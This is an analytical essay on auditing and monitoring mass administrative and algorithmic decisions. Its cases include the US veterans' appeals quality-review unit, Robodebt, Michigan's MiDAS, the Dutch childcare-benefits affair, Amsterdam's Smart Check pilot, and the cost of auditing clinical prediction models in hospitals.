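Reviewers who work through a queue have little time to ask why cases went wrong. An organisation can give that job to a separate unit, which examines a random sample and reports what it finds. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over disability pay and other veterans' benefits, has had such a unit for many years. Its judges and attorneys decide about 100,000 appeals a year. Although people make these decisions, the Board has the same difficulty checking so many of them as an organisation that automates its decisions.

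*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) evaluates a programme in which, for nearly 15 years, full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce reversals by a higher court.

Because drafts were selected for review at random, the process was a natural experiment. The reviewed drafts were on average like the others, so any later difference between the two groups would have come from the review. In internal records on nearly 600,000 cases, review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result.

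The likely explanation is that the same unit had to correct errors and produce the Board's accuracy figure. Every error it recorded made the Board look worse, and Ho and colleagues conclude from internal documents that meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. David Ames, one of the researchers, had been chief of the Board's quality review office (Stanford Law School, *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*). He said the Board had wasted some of its best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems" (Medical Xpress, *New research finds flaws in veterans*, 2019). The Board was reporting 94% accuracy at the time. Two of his co-authors, Ho and Marcus, add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve.

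Such a figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. In 2002, GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Board was understating its accuracy because it counted formatting flaws in decisions as errors. More recently the definition has been narrow. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony on behalf of GAO, reports that the unit's attorneys look only for errors they consider "undebatable", and that most of the attorneys and their chief must agree on each one.

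The court applies a different standard. From 2019 to 2022, it sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the cases veterans brought, and about three-quarters of the recorded reasons concerned poor explanations. Only dissatisfied veterans go to court, and the two sides often agree to return a case without a ruling, so the 80% figure is not the error rate for all the Board's decisions. But a unit that ignores debatable explanations will do little to reduce the number of cases returned for poor explanations.

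Judges were also free to ignore the unit's advice. In 2023 the Board didn't track whether they followed it, and its officials were unsure that tracking this would be useful, according to Curda.

The unit's sample was large enough to measure accuracy but much too small for most errors to be found and corrected. In 2023 the unit reviewed about 300 drafts a month, divided between an older and a newer appeals procedure, which is close to what the sample-size formula gives for a margin of five percentage points in each group. In the 2022 fiscal year, its attorneys found errors in 8.1% of the drafts they sampled under the newer procedure. If that rate applied to all the Board's work, about 700 of the roughly 8,600 decisions it issued each month would contain errors, and the unit would find about 24 faulty drafts. Even if judges corrected every error the unit found, more than 95% would remain.

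A unit of this size can therefore do much good only if its findings change how the other decisions are made. The Board's unit circulated a monthly digest of errors and ran training courses, but Curda found that the Board had not fully analysed what caused the most common errors or systematically assessed whether the training helped. The natural experiment can't show whether the training helped either, because it compares reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, and training that improved all the judges' work would have improved both.

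An agency that uses software can correct errors more easily, because one repair applies to every later decision, whereas each judge has to be persuaded separately. But the audit unit needs the authority to demand the repair, and its managers shouldn't be rewarded for a low error rate that they measure themselves. SNAP's federal re-reviews partly guard against this.

### A hearing for each person, or repairs to the system

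In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek makes a broader case for overseeing systems. Social-media platforms decide every day whether to remove enormous numbers of posts. Douek argues that the most important choices come earlier, when a company writes its rules, tunes its software and decides which kind of mistake it would rather make. Many lawmakers and scholars focus instead on the separate rulings, and want each user to receive reasons and a chance to appeal. But an appeal about one post reveals little about the earlier choices, and winning it doesn't change them. Douek wants regulators to make companies plan and document these choices and account for them publicly. She also wants companies to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with commercial or political interests in the outcome.

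The opposing claim is that each person is entitled to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The Court's main concern was that someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while the dispute continued. A low overall error rate does not help that person. A hearing also lets people correct the record with facts that only they know, and some would want one even if it never changed the result.

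Looking for faults in the system corrects more errors than individual hearings when the errors have a common cause. Suppose a system uses the wrong income limit and wrongly refuses 10,000 people, of whom one in 20 objects. Hearings correct 500 cases. Once staff see the pattern, they can correct the limit and reopen the other 9,500 files without waiting for complaints. But if each refusal results from a different misread document, there is no single fault to repair, and the applicant may be the only person who can point out the mistake.

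The cost of hearings rises with the number of objections, while finding and repairing a common fault costs about the same at any volume. As a system grows, overseeing it as a whole therefore becomes cheaper per decision than holding hearings. This may tempt an agency to cut back on hearings, but it does not affect whether people are entitled to them.

Oversight of the whole system can also fail, as it did at the Board. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, which draws on the same natural experiment, calls quality assurance the leading academic response to the limitations of *Goldberg*. Interviews with senior officials at three federal agencies showed that it was deeply unclear what the agencies wanted quality assurance to achieve. Individual appeals aren't enough, for the reasons Douek gives, but the veterans' study shows that an audit unit put in their place may change nothing.

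When people live on a benefit, the agency has good reason to keep the hearings and learn from them. Staff can record the cause of each successful appeal in a few minutes, and if several appeals have the same cause, the agency has reason to search for other people affected. Douek's priorities are easier to accept for a platform, where the usual harm is a deleted post and the volume of decisions is far higher.

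### Duties that depend on the stakes

The Canadian directive on automated decisions varies its requirements by system. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places its system on one of four impact levels. These were the levels as the directive stood in April 2024:

| Level | Likely impact of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, often reversible and brief | Software |
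| II | Moderate, often reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | High, often difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high, often irreversible and perpetual | A person |

The impact may be on people's rights, dignity, privacy, health or economic interests, or on an ecosystem.

The largest increase in cost comes between levels II and III. If a review costs 5 euros, a department with a million decisions a year pays nothing to review final decisions at level II and 5 million euros at level III. Since departments answer the questionnaire themselves, those near the boundary have a strong financial reason to describe their system's effects as moderate.

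The definitions of the levels don't mention volume. Volume might matter indirectly, because the definitions cover effects on communities as well as individuals. But a system with moderate effects on each person can be at level II whether it makes a thousand decisions a year or ten million.

Ignoring volume makes sense for duties that apply to every decision, such as having a person decide, because volume doesn't affect whether they are worthwhile, but it does affect whether a one-off duty is. Suppose an outside review costs 50,000 euros and lowers a system's error rate from 2% to 1.9%. With a thousand decisions a year, the review prevents one error in the first year, at a cost of 50,000 euros. With ten million, it prevents 10,000 errors, at 5 euros each.

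A rule could therefore base the requirement for a person to make each decision on the stakes alone, and the requirement for an outside audit on both stakes and volume. The EU already uses size this way when it requires audits of the largest online platforms. Under such a rule, a level II system that makes ten million decisions a year could still operate without a person making each decision, but its department would have to pay for an audit. A small office with the same software could skip the audit.

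## What happened where benefit agencies automated faster than they could check?

Benefit agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people, with little checking of individual cases, and later had to reverse the decisions. These cases can't show how often automation fails, because they became known as scandals and systems that work don't attract the same scrutiny. Measuring the failure rate would take something like SNAP's quality control, which samples correct decisions as well as incorrect ones.

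### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy did not create a debt by itself. Each year staff picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer reviewed each one, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023).

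The Australian scheme later called Robodebt began in 2015 as a budget measure. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. After some pilots, the department launched an online platform in September 2016. By Christmas, the law magazine LSJ reports, it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, about as many as staff used to review in a year. If former recipients did not respond, the department could bring in debt collectors and take the money from their tax refunds.

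Many of the debts were based on income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns 13,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Averaging assigns her 500 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 6,500 dollars.

The fault lay in the method and its legal basis, so the software could do this calculation without error and pass a test of whether it followed its specification. The Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

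The scheme ran in various forms until late 2019, when the Federal Court found it unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A later government has put the number of victims at more than 500,000.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), the aims included better customer service and more accurate data. MiDAS also decided whether people who had received unemployment benefits had committed fraud, until the agency gave these decisions back to trained staff in August 2015.

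The agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud penalties from this period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

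The agency reversed 44% of the cases in the second group, even though investigators had looked at them. The difference between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the software may have sent them a different kind of case. The review also covers only the automated period, so it can't show how many more people the agency accused than before.

One cause was another form of averaging. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them across the weeks of that quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned wages while on benefits. Partway through the review of the cases that involved staff, the agency traced 72% of the reversals to this problem, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

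The other cause was the decision to automate findings of fraud. In most of the reversals across the whole review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS had therefore often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. Software can compare two wage figures, but neither shows what the claimant intended, so better arithmetic would have solved only the first problem.

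Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters had complained about the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system before the state's auditor general published a critical audit in February 2016. By then the agency had stopped the automatic fraud decisions. It eventually promised refunds of more than $20.8 million. At the end of 2023 it was still planning to replace its technology, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

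### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch state helps households pay for childcare, rent and health insurance. In 2026 it expects to pay 8.3 million allowances to more than six million households, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 6 July. In 2019 it emerged that the government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who might be defrauding the childcare benefit. Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, faced false accusations over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

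This case has no clean before and after, and software explains less of it. A ministry letter of 3 July 2026, also titled *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, lists five criteria for deciding whether the authorities treated a parent with bias:

- they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- they demanded too many documents
- they carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation
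- they did not ask for information that was missing
- they refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

All five concern policy and the conduct of officials. A risk profile can influence whose file an official opens, and a discriminatory one concentrates the harm on certain groups. A more accurate profile would have sent fewer honest parents into this process but would not have made the process less harsh.

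About 69,000 people applied for compensation. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the state secretary's written answers to the lower house of parliament. Each receives at least 30,000 euros, and the average after a full assessment is about 40,400. By the end of 2025 the government had spent about 6.9 billion euros on the repair, out of a total budget of 11.3 billion.

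### The repair needed oversight too

The organisation that assesses the parents grew from 420 full-time staff in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025. The regular benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, had 1,840 at the start of 2026.

Even so, compensating the parents again meant choosing between quick decisions and careful ones. A short first test of each application rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. For parents with further losses, such as a house or a job, a committee assessed the actual damage case by case. About 9,000 were still waiting in March 2026, and clearing the queue would have taken another 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government therefore asked these parents to switch to schemes that pay standard amounts for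 each type of loss. One of these schemes handles about 300 claims a month but needs to handle at least 675 to meet the deadline at the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

Standard amounts save time because nobody has to calculate each loss, but some people will receive too much and others too little. The newspaper NRC claimed in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge, called this account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that old postal records can show that the authorities sent a parent a letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. She refused to repeat the assessments because this would cause delay and alarm parents who had been promised certainty.

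That is a fair reason not to reopen 43,753 cases, but a weaker reason not to measure the problem, since a random sample of about 400 files could estimate the share of wrong awards to within five percentage points. The state could also promise in advance not to reclaim any money. Parents in the sample would still have to give their accounts again, which some would find distressing.

The affair also interrupted ordinary oversight. Dienst Toeslagen stopped its intensive checks in 2020 and did not start phasing them back in until 2025. The government cannot say how much it loses to fraud and error, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026).

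### Who paid for the checking?

One explanation could fit all three cases. Automation made decisions cheap to issue, while recipients and the bodies that hear appeals bore the cost of contesting them, so the agency had little financial reason to check first.

Suppose an agency sends out demands for an average debt of D, and each demand costs i to issue. A share g of the debts are genuine, and people manage to have a share u of the wrong ones cancelled. If everyone else pays, the agency's net receipts per demand are

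D × [1 − (1 − g)u] − i

When u is small, accuracy hardly affects what the agency collects. With u at 7%, an agency that gets 70% of its demands wrong still collects an average of 95% of D per demand, compared with D if every demand were correct. If it checked every case first, it would pay for the checks and lose about 70% of its receipts. A low i also makes it profitable to pursue doubtful cases that would never have justified an hour of a caseworker's time.

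In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the automated period, about 7% of the total. The February 2016 audit found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If that rate applied to all 4,955 cases, appeals corrected about 4,560 wrong findings. The agency's own review later reversed another 43,928, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, so appeals would have caught fewer than one in ten of the wrong findings.

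A second state audit, in April 2016, found that many of the accused could not appeal in time because the agency had not properly notified them of the accusation in 2014. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that people also need to know how the software reached a decision to contest it, but agencies often don't disclose even which data it uses.

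According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), people who did appeal joined a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 unemployment appeals in April 2015, though not all of them concerned fraud. Appeals also took up time that does not appear in the agency's accounts. A lawyer told the station that she and her clients would prepare documents, take time off and travel to a hearing, then learn on arrival that the case was over.

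Robodebt fits the explanation well. The old system limited reviews to the number compliance officers could handle, so staff had to choose the strongest cases. The new one had no such limit, and a recipient who ignored a notice could be pursued by a debt collector. It also went back several years, and some people would no longer have had the payslips to prove what they had earned in a particular fortnight.

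The Dutch case fits only in part, because officials can overburden parents without software. The authorities demanded too many documents and did not always ask again when something was missing, so much of the burden of checking fell on parents. The courts took on some of the work too, mostly during the compensation process. By the end of 2025 judges had ordered the compensation organisation 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that fines for late decisions no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen conceded that the compensation system had not been scalable enough for so many parents.

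### What the agencies saved, and what repair cost

As a rough estimate for Michigan, if a case review costs $50, the agency saved about $2 million by leaving 40,195 cases to the software. It later reviewed all 62,784 unappealed cases, which would have cost $3.1 million at the same rate, and refunded $20.8 million. The refunds are not a loss in the same sense, since the agency had no right to the money. These figures leave out real losses, including the cost of the hearings and what people went through while they had to pay penalties they did not owe.

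Robodebt was supposed to save money by recovering debts. When the government cancelled the averaged debts, it lost that money but had still paid to send the notices, collect the debts and defend the class action. The Royal Commission then held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, and the federal government had to produce more than 958,000 documents for it, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

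In the Netherlands, the repair has cost more than the harsh methods could have saved in running costs. Running all the Dutch allowances, including the tax authority's share of the work, is expected to cost 389 million euros in 2026. Even if the harsh methods had saved that entire amount in each of the six years, the total would be 2.3 billion euros, a third of what the repair had cost by the end of 2025.

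Part of the Dutch bill reflects later political choices. About 60% of the recognised parents received exactly the minimum of 30,000 euros, which the government set regardless of what each had lost. It also paid an average of about 7,000 euros each to more than 115,000 children. Running the schemes takes up about 1.1 billion of the 4.3 billion euros budgeted from 2026 onwards.

### Would more monitoring have helped?

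A rival explanation is that leaders had warnings and chose not to act. If so, more monitoring would only have added to the warnings.

The strongest evidence comes from Australia. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Labor government says that Liberal ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years. That is one party's account of its opponents. But in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, Amy Schneider of Economic Justice Australia, an organisation for community legal centres, concludes from the Commission's report that people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. A monthly error rate would have added little to what they already knew.

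In Michigan, finding the fault would have taken very little work. The time-to-detection result implies that reviewers find a very common error almost at once, and 85% of the software's unappealed fraud findings did not survive review. On average, eight or nine of every ten such findings picked at random would have been wrong. Meanwhile, judges were rejecting nearly all the findings that reached them. This evidence does not show whether managers ignored the signs or never looked.

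In the Netherlands, "zero tolerance" was a deliberate approach, so an internal auditor who checked whether officials followed their instructions might well have reported that they did.

The two explanations are compatible. A manager is more likely to ignore a warning if other people suffer from the errors, and in the formula above, acting on the warning would have reduced the agency's income. So more monitoring alone probably would not have prevented these failures. It might have prevented them if the results had gone to someone who could stop the system and would be held responsible for leaving it on.

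### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check after testing it. The software was meant to select which welfare applications the city should investigate. Caseworkers make this selection, and more than half of the resulting investigations find nothing wrong. When the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, it hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

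The developers trained the software on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. In the first test, in May 2022, it was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The team then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, after which the software wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often.

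The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before replacing them. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

From April to July 2023, Amsterdam tested the software on nearly 1,600 real applications. Staff still made every decision, and one employee checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation before another began one, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national register of algorithms. The software flagged more people, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, as the caseworkers had done.

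In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing.

De Koning had a statistical point, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for a test of bias. If they fell into two equal groups and the software wrongly flagged about 5% of each, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about two percentage points. Some of the change since the earlier tests could therefore have been due to chance. But the software offered no benefit in the pilot, so more testing would not have been worthwhile.

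The city estimates that it spent about 500,000 euros on the project, plus 35,000 euros for the consulting firm Deloitte. That is less than three months of the projected savings, or the average compensation for 13 parents in the childcare-benefits affair. Ending the project cost little because caseworkers had kept doing the job throughout.

A council of benefit recipients and advocates in Amsterdam had opposed the project since 2022, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that such an experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy that the city had ended the pilot and gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured. By mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed the report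 it had promised on that bias.

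## What does it cost a hospital to monitor an algorithm, and who can afford it?

Amsterdam spent about half a million euros developing and testing a system that it then abandoned. Many hospitals buy their software or get it with their electronic health records, so they pay for testing but not development. Testing alone can be fairly cheap. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports that an audit of two models at Stanford's hospital in California took 115 hours of work, but eight to ten months to finish.

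### Stanford's audit

Both models estimate which patients are likely to die within about a year, so that doctors can ask them in good time what care they want. Epic supplies one, the End-of-Life Index, and Stanford built the other. The auditors tested Epic's model in primary care, on the cancer wards and on the general wards, and Stanford's model only on the wards.

Checking whether the predictions came true would have taken a year or more, so the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care). If the doctor said no, the patient counted as high-risk. Each answer took a minute or two, compared with 8.4 hours for a SNAP review, but it is a rough substitute for the real outcome. In 16 earlier studies, doctors using this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died. Doctors on the wards could also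 see the Stanford model's flag when they answered, which probably made that model look better than it was.

The auditors needed few answers. They wanted to compare the number of high-risk patients with the number the model predicted, precisely enough that a perfect model would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.34 for the ratio of the two. If p is the share of patients at high risk, their sample sizes follow

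n ≈ 44 × (1 − p)/p

They expected p to be 20% in primary care, 40% on the general wards and 70% on the cancer wards, which gives 176, 66 and 19 answers respectively. The formula has the same form as the one for rare errors, and it also doesn't include the total number of patients.

Most of the work lay elsewhere:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Processing and analysing the data | 48 |
| Asking doctors for answers | 24 |
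| Setting up a reward for answering (chocolate) | 24 |
| Calculating the sample size | 15 |
| Answering the questions and recording the answers | 9 |
| Surveying the people who would decide on the models | 8 |
| Presenting the results to them | 1 |

These hours add up to 129, but Lu and colleagues report 115 as an average across the three settings, and some tasks may not have been necessary in all of them. On the cancer wards, for example, two of the authors answered the questions themselves, so the chocolate was presumably unnecessary. The 9 hours for answers also look like an average, because the doctors gave 982 answers in all, which would take about 20 hours at one or two minutes each. If these figures are averages, the whole project took about 345 hours, although the paper's abstract gives 115 for the audit.

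Lu and colleagues estimate that they could repeat their 115-hour audit in 75 hours, because about 40 of the original hours went on reworking code and presentations.

The audit was delayed for months because the auditors and doctors had other work, and the auditors had to win the doctors' cooperation and then wait for their answers. An employee with special access also had to extract Epic's predictions, and several IT groups had to work together to supply lists of each doctor's patients. Lu and colleagues think a hospital with established procedures could finish in a few weeks. But Stanford already had its patient data in a common research format, and a hospital without one would probably need more than 115 hours.

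A delayed audit also exposes more patients to a faulty model as volume grows, even though the audit takes no more hours. Stanford's own model stayed in use on the general wards during the audit. If a hospital applies a faulty model to 20,000 patients a year, it will have applied it to about 15,000 in the nine months before anyone sees the results.

The sample was large enough to assess the models overall, but too small to assess them for most groups of patients. On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 27% of the patients whom doctors considered high-risk. Among Hispanic patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other", it flagged only 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. For many other groups, the auditors had fewer than ten relevant patients and could draw no conclusion. They also lost about a quarter of the ward doctors' answers for Epic's model, and nearly half for Stanford's, because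 they couldn't match those answers to a prediction and the patient's records. Some hospitals don't have enough patients in the smaller groups to get a reliable result.

### How many patients share the cost?

An audit that takes 115 hours works out to about 41 seconds per patient if it covers 10,000 patients, and 0.4 seconds if it covers a million. A single hospital will rarely reach a million. If a hospital with 400 beds kept every bed full and patients stayed four days on average, it would admit 36,500 a year and need 27 years to get there. In that time it would have to repeat the audit many times, because the software and the patients would change.

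Critical access hospitals in the United States are mostly rural and have about 25 beds at most. On the same assumptions, such a hospital would admit about 2,300 patients a year and spend three minutes per patient on the audit.

Models that also score outpatients cover more people. Epic's sepsis tool can produce more than a million scores in a year at a large hospital. But a hospital's income depends on how many patients it treats, so the cost of an audit per score is a poor guide to whether the hospital can afford it.

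A small hospital can't save much by asking for fewer answers. At Stanford, answering took only 9 of the 115 hours, so halving the sample would have saved four or five hours, plus perhaps some of the time spent asking. The square-root rule, under which smaller systems should have smaller samples, makes little difference here because it applies to the cost of the reviews themselves.

Small hospitals may also have too few patients for monitoring. If only 2% of patients have the outcome a model predicts, the formula requires about 2,160 patients. A 400-bed hospital admits that many in three weeks, while the 25-bed hospital would need nearly a year, even if it could include every patient.

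The number of patients also depends on the tool. Since the audit, Stanford has made an assessment compulsory for every AI system proposed for use in its hospitals. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six assessments. (FURM stands for fair, useful and reliable AI models.) The tools would have affected anywhere from several dozen to tens of thousands of patients a year. A 115-hour audit would take 2.3 hours per patient for a tool that affects 50 people a year, and 14 seconds per patient for one that affects 30,000. Even a large hospital therefore can't spread the cost of checking a specialised tool over many patients.

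### Assessing a tool before anyone installs it

A FURM assessment has three stages. In the first, which the hospital can carry out before anyone has trained a model, assessors consider whether the tool is worth having. They describe the problem and draw the planned workflow, then simulate how useful the tool would be, project its effect on the hospital's finances and interview people about ethical concerns. In the second stage, they examine how to test the model and connect it to the hospital's systems. In the third, they plan how to monitor the tool and measure its effects.

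The simulation includes both the model's accuracy and what staff can do with its results. For example, if a model correctly identifies 100 patients a week for a clinic that can see 20, a more accurate model may not help much. A hospital that tests only accuracy could easily miss this limit.

The work requires a coordinator to collect contributions from clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators. Stanford has all of these people, but a small hospital may have none who can spare the time.

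Two of the six tools went on to planning and implementation. The other four had not necessarily failed, because the assessors also discuss changes that could make a tool acceptable. But if the hospital never adopts those four, it pays for three assessments for every tool it adopts. This can still save money. If a 20,000 dollar assessment stops the hospital from spending 200,000 dollars on a tool it can't use, the money saved covers the cost of ten assessments.

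Hospitals with many tools to check can also hire staff more easily. At 115 hours per audit, one person working 1,800 hours a year could audit about 15 tools. A hospital with three tools needs only a fifth of that person's time, and few data scientists will take such a small part-time job in a remote town. The hospital can hire a consultant instead, but a consultant will take longer to learn how it records its data.

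### What two published prices include

The common claim that it costs a hospital over 200,000 dollars to integrate a single model goes back to *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data* (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017). The paper put the cost of one tool at Duke University's health system, which identifies patients with chronic kidney disease who should see a specialist, at 217,138 dollars.

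The amount covers validating the tool and integrating it into clinical work. A later paper from the same institution, *Machine Learning in Health Care*, rounds it to 220,000 dollars and says it also includes development. It is therefore unclear exactly what the amount covers, but in either version it is the cost of getting a tool into use, so it can't be used to estimate what monitoring costs each year.

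Sendak and colleagues estimated that repeating this work in every multihospital system in the country would cost $38.8 million, or about 179 times what Duke paid. Every buyer would have to pay for most of the same development and validation again, even though software is cheap to copy.

An audit is cheap by comparison. At 100 dollars an hour, Stanford's 115 hours would cost 11,500 dollars, about 5% of Duke's bill, and 345 hours would cost 16% of it.

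The other price is 1.7 million dollars over five years for four tools, or 425,000 dollars per tool. It appears in *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* (Nievelstein, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by children's radiologists. But the original study put the cost at 1,780,480 dollars for a platform with 14 applications, according to *AI Radiology ROI Calculator Study Projects 451 Percent ROI Over Five Years* (Hall, 2024). That would be about 127,000 dollars per application, less than a third as much.

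The study was also a spreadsheet projection. The lead author worked for Bayer, the drug and imaging company that owns the platform. The reported return of 451% doesn't match the figures, because revenue of 3.56 million dollars on costs of 1.78 million is a return of 100%. The estimate of 425,000 dollars per tool is a poor basis for hospital planning, and the larger total doesn't separate monitoring from other costs.

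Nievelstein and colleagues suggest a more useful way to count costs, separating one-off costs, such as security reviews and connections to other software, from licences and from maintenance, which includes safety monitoring. *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox* puts licences at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 euros a year for one application, before deployment costs.

Two hypothetical hospitals install the same tool. Integration costs 200,000 euros, spread over five years, and the licence costs 30,000 euros a year. Monitoring takes 250 hours a year at 80 euros an hour, with 75 hours for a repeat audit and the rest for routine checks.

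| | Cost per year, euros | Per patient with 2,000 patients | Per patient with 40,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 40,000 | 20.00 | 1.00 |
| Licence | 30,000 | 15.00 | 0.75 |
| Monitoring | 20,000 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
| Total | 90,000 | 45.00 | 2.25 |

In this example monitoring accounts for less than a quarter of the bill, so a hospital that can afford the tool can probably afford to monitor it too. But monitoring is the easiest part to leave out, because the software keeps running without it but stops if the hospital doesn't pay for the licence.

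Monitoring could be most of the cost of a tool that comes with the hospital's records software. Connecting the tool may cost very little, and the vendor may charge by the number of examinations, so a small hospital would pay a small fee. Such a tool is tempting for a small hospital because the price leaves out the monitoring that the hospital should do itself.

### Monitoring after the launch

An audit before launch can't find a fault that arises later. Wang and Wang reviewed what happens after hospitals start using AI for tasks such as documentation, scheduling and coordination. They conclude that monitoring needs continuous staffing, and that someone must have the time and authority to act on the results.

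Their best example is from UW Health, where coding accuracy in AI-drafted notes fell from 79% to 35% after a template change. The hospital group noticed the drop because it had dashboards, a weekly review and a team drawn from several departments. It fixed the problem and changed how it introduced new users to the software.

About two dozen randomly chosen notes would be enough to detect a fall from 79% to 35%, so how often someone reviews the notes matters much more than how many they review. If an organisation produces 1,000 such notes a week, the fall adds 440 badly coded notes each week. A weekly review would catch it after a few hundred, while a yearly audit would take six months on average, by which time there would be more than 11,000.

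The fault seems to have come from how the hospital group had set up its notes. A vendor monitoring the same software at its other customers would have seen nothing wrong. Some monitoring therefore has to happen locally, or at least use local data, even if [hospitals share the rest](#).

Weekly reviews soon take more time than an audit. If five people meet for an hour a week and each spends another hour on preparation or repairs, they spend 520 hours a year, more than four times the 115 hours Stanford's audit took. For a tool used on 10,000 patients a year, that is about three minutes per patient. An organisation with several tools can reduce the time spent on each by reviewing them at the same meeting.

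UW Health is a single organisation, and employees of the software's vendor co-wrote its report. We also can't infer from its experience how often such faults occur. A hospital might review its notes every week for years and find nothing serious. Even then, the value of the reviews depends on what would have happened without them, which seldom appears in a hospital's accounts.

### How little anyone knows about the cost

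Few studies have measured the cost of monitoring. Wang and Wang cite a 2026 review of 117 economic evaluations of AI, of which only 28% reported the cost of implementation and 57% the cost of operation. They also examined 12 hospital deployments in detail. Reports on five describe some kind of monitoring or maintenance, but none gives a complete cost.

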